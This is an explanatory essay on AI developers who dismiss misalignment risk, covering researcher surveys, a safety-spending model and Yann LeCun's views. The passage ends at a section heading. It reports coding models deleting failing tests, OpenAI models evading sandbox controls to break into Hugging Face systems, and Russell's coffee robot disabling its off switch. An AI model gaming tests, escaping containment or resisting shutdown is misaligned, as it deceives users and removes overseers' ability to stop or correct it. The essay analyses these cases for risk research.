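# AI developers who dismiss misalignment risk, and whether that belief leads to unsafe building

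## What it means to dismiss misalignment risk, and how belief affects safety spending

Misalignment means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. Many AI scientists fear that misalignment in a very capable system could end in catastrophe, and in May 2023 some of the best known signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other AI developers and researchers see little to fear. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who expects AI to be controllable and puts the chance at effectively zero.

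Dismissal is the sincere belief that serious misalignment is impossible, very unlikely or easy to fix. A skeptic is anyone who holds that belief, for whatever reason. Neither word implies that the belief is false, and skeptics may be right. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of switching off an advanced AI system, concludes that understanding that problem more clearly may undercut some traditional arguments for existential risk. Whether a belief is true, whether someone who voices it is sincere, and how it affects what they do are separate questions.

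### Misalignment and loss of control

In an everyday case of misalignment, a programmer asks a coding model to make software pass its tests, and the model deletes the tests that fail. The programmer restores the tests and loses an afternoon. On the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one commenter complained that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting failing tests. Engineers call such shortcuts reward hacking, which Fortune (2026) describes as a type of misalignment.

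In a severe case in July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Official definitions differ on how permanent it has to be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, suggest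 grading events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The deleted tests are a deviation at most. The Hugging Face break-in was far more serious, but OpenAI was able to investigate it and publish an account a month later, so it fell well short of a strict loss of control.

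Much of the disagreement is about whether small failures predict large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as an open question. It also lists three requirements for a loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, be inclined to do so, and operate in a setting that gives it the access to do harm.

### Four forms of dismissal

Some skeptics hold that AI will have no harmful goals because it is a tool, and tools don't have goals. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics, 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives". MIRI's *The Problem* gives the standard reply. It argues that a system that can finish long tasks in a world full of obstacles has to keep steering toward an outcome, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense, and that a shutdown is one more obstacle. Its example is Stockfish,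 a chess program that plays to win whatever its opponent does. But the example also supports the skeptics, because Stockfish considers nothing outside the game and so does nothing to protect its own power supply. The main question is whether systems that work on the whole world, as AI agents increasingly do, will stay that narrow.

Another way to dismiss the risk is to accept that AI systems may act on goals but hold that ordinary training makes them obey. Developers commonly show people pairs of a model's answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the preferred one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, accept that this makes models easier to use but doubt that it will work for very powerful systems. MIRI objects that training shapes how a model behaves when observed but only loosely determines its underlying goals. Similarly, natural selection favored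 traits that helped humans reproduce, and one result was a taste for sugar, which leads people to eat badly now that junk food exists. A skeptic can answer that, unlike evolution, this training starts with a model that has already learned a detailed picture of good conduct from an enormous body of human writing, and only has to bring it out.

Some people dismiss the risk because they think dangerous AI is too far off to matter. Of Field's respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that beats the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that attention to extinction in the distant future may keep people from dealing with harms that AI does today. Agüera y Arcas is a vice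 president at Google, so the argument has support inside a leading developer. Unlike people who hold the other beliefs, those who think dangerous AI is far off must either change their minds or revise their predicted date as systems improve.

The last form is fixing after the fact, which means finding and correcting misalignment once it appears in use. People who hold this view may fully expect misalignment, but they expect it to behave like a software bug, which someone reports and someone else repairs. If all else fails, they expect to use the off switch, and 35% of Field's respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". MIRI objects that some problems will not appear until a system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. A commenter under the essay replied that a change of conditions does not by itself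 make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The same commenter conceded that the case where the AI works against its overseers is dangerous, because a problem then stays hidden for as long as hiding it is useful.

These beliefs tend to occur together. Field found that experts who see AI as a tool were also more likely to believe that humans can switch it off and that people overstate its catastrophic risks.

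### Racing anyway, and welcoming replacement

Developers can take AI risk seriously and still build quickly. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) names Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis among the experts who have warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes, and all three run leading AI companies. Game theory offers an explanation. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hits every player no matter who caused it. Each player therefore faces the same loss whether it moves now or waits, so even an enormous disaster deters nobody. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a milder result for two firms facing a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. In that model, racing at full speed can still be each firm's best response to the other, but pacing is easier to sustain if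 the firms also count the losses to society.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers some behavioral evidence. In its laboratory game, players' choices depended on what the opponent did, who was ahead and how the first round went. These patterns are only suggestive, because they come from exploratory analysis of a short, stylized race. None of these mechanisms requires anyone to be wrong about the risk, so better evidence of danger might change a skeptic's plans without changing those of a developer who is racing.

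It is hard to tell from outside whether an AI company puts off safety work because it believes problems can be fixed later or because of competition. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes competing AI firms as largely taking a "we'll deal with it when we get there" approach to catastrophic risk, and attributes this to competition. A company that sincerely believed in fixing problems after the fact would act in much the same way.

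Wanting AI to replace people or escape their control is also different from dismissing misalignment risk, because a person who wants this may think a loss of control quite likely and not mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the belief that less human control over AI is desirable as one possible motive for undermining that control, and says it is very uncertain how common the belief is. An online *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists "Anthropociders" separately from groups such as "Why-skeptics" and "Solvabilists".

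One careless developer might matter because a system that nobody can stop would harm people other than its maker. MIRI expects that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with the wrong goals would kill everyone. According to the proliferation argument, one careful developer is not enough to prevent this, because others will later be able to build the same thing carelessly.

### An illustrative model of safety effort

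The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a developer's belief about misalignment risk could change its spending on safety. It does not estimate any real company's budget.

A builder picks an amount of safety effort *s*, and each unit costs *c*. The builder believes that without any effort the chance of disaster is *p*, and that every unit of effort shrinks the remaining chance by the same proportion, at a rate *k*. A disaster would cost the builder *L*. The builder chooses *s* to minimize the cost of the effort plus the expected loss:

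c·s + p·L·exp(−k·s)

One more unit of effort costs *c* and reduces the expected loss by p·L·k·exp(−k·s). Effort pays until the two are equal, which gives

s = ln(pLk/c)/k

If pLk is at most *c*, even the first unit costs more than it saves and the best effort is zero.

In this example, *s* is in units of $100 million, c = 1, L = 1,000 (a loss of $100 billion) and k = 0.5, so each $100 million spent cuts the remaining risk by about 39%. The assumed true chance of disaster without safety spending is 10%.

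| Chance the builder believes in | Best effort | Risk the builder thinks remains | Risk that really remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about $780 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | about $320 million | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1% | nothing | 0.1% | 10% |

Every builder who spends anything on safety stops when they believe the risk is down to 0.2%. An error in their belief therefore changes the remaining risk by the same factor. A builder who underestimates the danger tenfold saves $460 million but ends up with ten times the risk. A builder who believes the risk is below 0.2% to begin with spends nothing.

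A builder can fall below that line without being very dogmatic. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that successive safeguards fail, each one assuming that the earlier ones have failed. By the same method, a builder who is 80% sure of each of the four forms of dismissal puts the chance that all four are wrong at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, and spends nothing. But this assumes the builder would still be 80% sure of each one if the others had proved wrong. If powerful AI has arrived early, with harmful goals that training did not remove, easy repair looks less likely. If confidence in easy repair falls to 50%, the product is 0.4%, enough to justify spending about $140 million.

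Trust in ordinary training or in later repair may also affect spending by raising *k*, the builder's estimate of how effective safety work is. A builder who accepts the 10% chance but thinks safety work is ten times as effective as it is (*k* = 5) spends about $124 million and leaves a true risk of 5.4%. Too little confidence can also reduce spending: at *k* = 0.01 or less, a builder who accepts the 10% chance concludes that nothing works and spends nothing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a race between developers who disagree about how costly safety is. When their beliefs differ enough, and under some further assumptions, a subsidy improves overall safety more if it goes to the developer who thinks safety is expensive.

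Nobody knows the real value of *k*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats how much protection a month of research provides as its central unknown. Jones uses the same exponential curve but assumes that no spending can remove a portion of the risk, which he sets at half in his baseline. With that change, the worried builder in the table would spend about $640 million and still face a 5.2% risk.

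### What the model leaves out

The $100 billion covers only the builder's own loss, which cannot exceed what the company has. A disaster could cost everyone else far more. Jones notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. At that value, the deaths of all roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. With *L* set to that figure, the builder who believes in a 0.1% chance spends about $1.9 billion, and the one who believes in 10% spends about $2.9 billion. The curve is unreliable for losses that large, but it still shows that low belief leads to zero spending largely because the builder counts so little of the harm.

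Making developers pay for the harm they cause would only partly solve this problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes are not enough when developers' beliefs about risk differ. A charge imposed only after a disaster has little effect on a developer who is certain there won't be one.

The model also leaves out the testing that companies do for ordinary product reasons. A coding assistant that deletes tests is a bad product, and its maker will fix it whatever the company believes about extinction risk. Some safety research also makes models more capable, as Gan points out, which gives a skeptic a commercial reason to fund it and makes safety budgets hard to interpret. Suppose product work amounts to $200 million of safety effort. The builder who believes the risk is 0.1% then unintentionally reduces the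 true risk from 10% to 3.7%. But product testing mostly finds the faults that customers run into, and a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test would pass. If the same $200 million is only a fifth as effective against that kind of failure, the remaining risk is about 8%.

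## What surveys of AI researchers show

Since 2023, three teams have surveyed AI researchers about the dangers of AI. In the best-known survey, half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. In the largest, about 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. These results are compatible because a person can think a disaster is possible and still worry more about something else. Neither figure measures how many researchers dismiss misalignment risk, but other answers in the surveys allow a rough estimate.

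### Probabilities of extinction in the AI Impacts survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, emailed every author it could find who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and participants received $50. About 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 researchers replied, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of the three at random.

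| What probability do you put on ... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing this outcome? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question comes closest to asking about loss of control. Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general category includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, so the wording of the questions probably affected the answers.

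Nearly all respondents assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run outcomes of building machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%. 58% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance.

Most respondents took misalignment seriously as a technical problem. Grace and colleagues showed some of them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody intended. Of those respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other AI problems. Someone who plans to fix misalignment after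 it appears could give these answers.

The 2023 survey predates incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and opinions may have changed a good deal since. Researchers' views on extinction changed less between the 2022 and 2023 editions than their views on timing. The year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean answer to the first extinction question rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she had also run a 2024 edition, with results to follow.

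### Why only 3% named existential risk as their chief worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, without offering payment. The team analyzed 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of the people emailed. The paper's stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey. The paper came out in March 2026, but the opinions in it are from mid-2024.

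The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk.

The 3% figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of respondents, since one answer could be placed in up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges that the sorting involved subjective judgment and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

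Even 8.4% is far below half, but the UCL team asked people to pick a worry, while AI Impacts asked them for a probability. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that AI is already spreading false news could truthfully answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL. If every researcher thought this way, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and nobody in the UCL survey would name extinction as their chief worry.

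The AI Impacts respondents showed the same pattern when they rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were "not set right" came seventh in the ranking that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give in the October 2025 journal version of the paper.

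The 3% also doesn't measure dismissal, because a researcher can worry most about jobs without denying that AI could escape control. Only 1.4% of the UCL respondents wrote that nothing worried them. The 5.1% who named hype are probably closer to the skeptics. Among researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype and only 1% named existential risk or alignment. Among those who did, the figures were 2% and 5%. This is consistent with dismissing the risk because dangerous AI seems too far away.

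### Criticism of the AI Impacts questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. He explained his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that can outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to human existence.

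Grace replied that at least one survey should cover whether researchers consider existential risk a concern. She also argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular donor.

Dietterich is right that some questions assume such machines will exist, but that assumption does not explain the headline result. The question with five outcomes tells respondents to make the assumption, and its mean was 9%. The three extinction questions do not, and the first of them had a higher mean of 16.2%.

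The framing of the question also affects the answers. People asked to divide 100% among five outcomes, most of them mild, give the worst one a lower probability than people asked only about extinction. A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as a caution, found a much larger effect. College graduates in that study gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that other researchers have not yet replicated the finding, and that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is partly persuasive, but a researcher with no settled estimate might still type 5% to mean "unlikely, though I can't rule it out", and that answer is weak evidence of what the person would do when running a company.

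The other serious doubt is that 85% of the researchers invited did not reply. The invitation did not mention extinction, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few skeptics can have quit in protest partway through, though some may never have started. Of the respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the less worried researchers were 28% less likely to reply, the two groups would be the same size among all researchers, and a bias that large is quite possible. For the worried group to be only a quarter of all researchers, the others would have to be about a quarter as likely to reply, which is much harder to believe. It is therefore uncertain whether half of all researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but a large minority almost certainly saw a real risk.

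O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge and so hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace criticizes the UCL survey for its lower response rate and for reporting no effort to measure who failed to reply. Both criticisms are fair. Respondents to a probability question have to give a precise number even though they may not have a precise view, while an open question about one worry doesn't record their other worries.

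### Whether unfamiliarity causes low concern

Severin Field's survey is far smaller but measures skeptics' beliefs more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 personal contacts on LinkedIn, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111.

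Opinions form two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to want AGI sooner. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and prefer a slower pace.

The abstract reports that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the main text has 77%). In the same sample, 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements, so some researchers who say that their profession should be concerned are evidently not very concerned themselves.

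Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

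Field takes this to suggest that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching skeptics the basic arguments should make many of them more careful. But the correlation for instrumental convergence is only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

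A person's job could also explain both their familiarity with safety terms and their view of the risks. Ten people, about 9% of the sample, were safety researchers, who use the terms at work and mostly chose that work because they were worried. Their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against about 3.3 for everyone else. If the safety researchers averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else about 1, with a standard deviation of 1.35 across the sample, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about −0.22 from the difference between the two groups alone, even if familiarity made no difference among ordinary academics and engineers.

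The AI Impacts data seem at first to give much stronger support to Field's explanation. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them.

The 71% is almost certainly a mistake. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the paper reports a median of 5%. The figure seems to have been swapped with the one for extremely good outcomes, which is 41%. Swapping them back makes the comparison 34% against 41%, which fits the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%. It also fits Grace's remark in the AI Impacts FAQ that people who have thought more give "similar and somewhat higher numbers". Whatever the correct figure, Grace and colleagues warn that people may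 think a lot about the subject because they are concerned.

Researchers who know little about AI risk do not reliably dismiss it either. Grace found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject still gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or disempowerment. Field found no clear change in opinion after participants read short texts on AI risk, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Unfamiliarity may explain some skepticism, but these surveys give little reason to think it explains most of it.

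### How the choice of people shapes the result

In February 2026 the organizers of a small summit on existential risk polled attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equaled the median among researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The organizers cautioned that such a group leans toward people who had already concluded that the risk deserves their attention.

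People who came to an event at Harvard University were more worried than AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, on an adapted version of a question that drew a mean of 16.2% from the researchers. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, are at the other extreme. Karger and colleagues questioned 88 of them in 2022, along with a group of AI experts.

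| Group | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, at any time | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 40–60% |

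The rows are not strictly comparable because the outcomes and dates differ. But the medians differ more than a hundredfold, and much of that probably comes from who took part. A headline about what "experts" think of AI risk means little without a description of the experts.

The same sorting probably happens inside AI companies. Someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone has a strong reason not to help build it, unless they think their presence makes the outcome safer. Companies may therefore employ two unusual groups, people who see little danger and people who see a great deal and want to help reduce it. A survey of all AI researchers would not show either group clearly.

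### How many researchers dismiss the risk

*expert survey on ai risk* (2024), a blog post that appears to reprint a news article, reports second-hand that 25% of respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance. The 2023 results are compatible with that figure. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% can have ruled out the bad one.

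Other answers suggest a similar range for the share of researchers who dismiss the risk. In 2023, 11% of the researchers AI Impacts asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, and another 44% thought they did to a large extent. The 42% who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% are a generous upper limit, because some of them answered 3% or 4%. Field's figures for particular beliefs, such as the 35% who trusted the off switch, fall in between.

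A 2022 survey of computational linguists gives a higher number. According to Grace and colleagues, 64% of its 327 respondents rejected the statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, someone could reject that statement only because they expect such a catastrophe to come later. The survey also predates ChatGPT, whose release changed many people's expectations.

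A reasonable estimate is that about a quarter of AI researchers dismissed misalignment risk outright between 2022 and 2024, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to two-fifths. The estimate is rough partly because researchers' answers about extinction don't reliably show what they think about misalignment. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at zero may still expect misaligned systems to do serious but repairable damage, while one who puts it at 5% may be thinking only of terrorists with AI-designed viruses and consider misalignment easy to fix.

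The number of researchers who put the risk near zero matters more for safety spending than the median estimate does. In the previous section's illustrative model, a builder who puts the risk at 5% spends about $640 million on safety, only about $140 million less than one who puts it at 10%. Only builders who put the risk close to zero spend nothing.

### Why researchers are a poor guide to the people who decide on releases

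Few of the people in these surveys will ever decide whether to release an advanced AI model. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organizations. In a random sample of the people Grace and colleagues contacted, the share working in industry was only 61% as high among those who replied as among those who did not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to reply. Field's sample included about 18 people from industry. None of the three teams reports separate results for the few companies that build the most capable models.

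It is unclear whether people in industry are more dismissive than academics. AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in both groups, and Karanam found that about the same share of each group named existential risk. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI. Field's industry respondents also agreed somewhat more than the academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (an average of 3.57 against 3.27 out of 5), but with 18 people that difference could easily be chance.

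The main problem, which better sampling would not fix, is that companies do not decide by averaging their researchers' opinions. A chief executive or a board can release a model over the objections of most of the staff, so a few dismissive leaders can matter more than thousands of worried researchers. Suppose that a quarter of potential leaders dismiss the risk and that five companies each pick a leader at random. The chance that at least one company picks a leader who dismisses the risk is 76%, and with ten companies it is 94%. Real companies do not pick leaders at random, and enthusiasm for building AI probably helps a candidate, which may push the true odds up. But some of the most enthusiastic builders also warn of catastrophe, so the only way to find out what a particular leader believes is to look at what that person has said and done.

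## Yann LeCun's case that AI will be controllable

Yann LeCun builds AI and has argued since at least 2019 that people will be able to control it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He led AI science at Meta for twelve years, left in November 2025, and is now executive chairman of his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about AI, but Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about it wiping out humanity.

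LeCun told the Google executive James Manyika, in a conversation published as *Learning Abstractions* (2026), that machines will one day match humans in every domain. He expects people to direct such machines as a boss directs a staff of smarter employees.

LeCun's business now depends on some of these views, since AMI Labs raised its money by claiming that its rivals' approach is a dead end. But in 2019, when he worked for Facebook (now Meta), he already believed that AI would be controllable, so he did not invent the position to sell AMI.

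### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun thinks people fear AI because they confuse intelligence with ambition. In a 2019 opinion piece for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do". He points out that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and show no urge to dominate. He also argues that engineers choose a machine's objectives and have no reason to include a desire for power.

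Critics respond with instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a capable system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a Facebook thread about the article. The blog post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose a delivery earns the robot a reward of 1, a person will switch it off before it delivers the coffee with probability *q*, and it has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *q* if it doesn't, so it presses the button whenever *q* is above zero. Russell is right that this is simple mathematics.

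LeCun replied that no competent engineer would build that robot. Cars would also kill people without brakes, so engineers fit them. The robot's brake could be a penalty *h* for disabling a person. Pressing the button then yields 1 − *h*, so the robot presses it only if *h* is smaller than *q*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, a penalty larger than 1 always stops the robot from pressing it. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they fight back. Unlike LeCun's penalty, that deterrent weakens as the robot grows more powerful.

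But a penalty on one button does not cover the robot's other options, such as locking the person out of the kitchen. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that he wanted to prevent that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

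LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself. This works for errands but not for open-ended jobs, such as another commenter's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun added that people can add terms to the objective when they see bad behavior, and that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. If all else failed, he said, a second AI designed only to neutralize the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Bengio took Russell to be worried that the defending AI could be misaligned as well. LeCun compared the defending AI to a police force with authority over AI systems but not over humans, though engineers would still have to get that limit right.

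Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might simply accept more risk than Russell. He wrote that a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned values was perhaps enough for them but not for Russell. The remaining 0.1% is small enough that the builder in the first section's illustrative model spends nothing on safety. In 2019, Bengio himself thought a solution was uncertain but reasonable to expect. LeCun's conclusion has not changed since then, but by May 2026 Bengio was warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

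*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a later philosophy paper, disputes part of the theory, the claim that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals from change. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take a step needed for any goal it still has. If that is correct, a machine may have less reason to resist the updates LeCun wants to make. However, the coffee robot would still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because its goal is still to deliver the coffee.

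Recent AI agents have overturned one of LeCun's 2019 premises. He wrote then that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for an objective in the real world. He compared having the debate before such a design was in sight to arguing about the sex of angels. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models worked out for themselves how to break into another company. LeCun says the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. If so, they needed no urge to dominate, as he has always maintained, but they broke in as a step toward an assigned task, which is the kind of behavior Russell's argument predicts.

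### Language models as a dead end

LeCun also argues that today's leading systems cannot become superhuman. A large language model (LLM) produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. In the conversation with Manyika, he said this works because a language has a limited number of words, so a model can assign a probability to each. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. A pure LLM also does not search for the best answer or work out how its actions would affect the world.

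He often compares AI with children and animals. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) noted that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that any house cat can plan complex actions. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026). The industry has invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence, an assumption he called "complete BS" in a lecture (Brown University, 2026).

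Critics can reply that developers no longer rely on pure LLMs. Developers have a model generate many candidate answers, score them and keep the best, then train it on the results. LeCun calls this a "very primitive" form of the search he has in mind, but acknowledges that it suits proofs and programs because a computer can check them automatically. Such systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

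His public statements have shifted accordingly. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he said AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". In Seoul that October, according to Park's Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (2026), he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are very large, so the progress of 2025 and 2026 has weakened his claim that LLM-based systems cannot reason their way to new results. It has weakened his claim about the physical world much less, because proving a theorem is poor evidence that a machine could learn to drive in 20 hours.

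Even if LeCun is right that LLMs understand the physical world less well than a cat does, they could still be dangerous on a computer network. An attempt to break into a computer, like an attempt to prove a theorem, either works or doesn't, so an AI can practice with automatic feedback.

LeCun does not regard LLMs as safe either. At Davos in January 2026 he called agents based on them "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of his interview there. According to a description of another 2026 interview, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he considers LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and predicts that the industry will recognize the need for a different approach by early 2027. If that prediction comes true, superhuman AI will be closer to what LeCun is building, and its safety will depend on his design.

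### Objectives with guardrails

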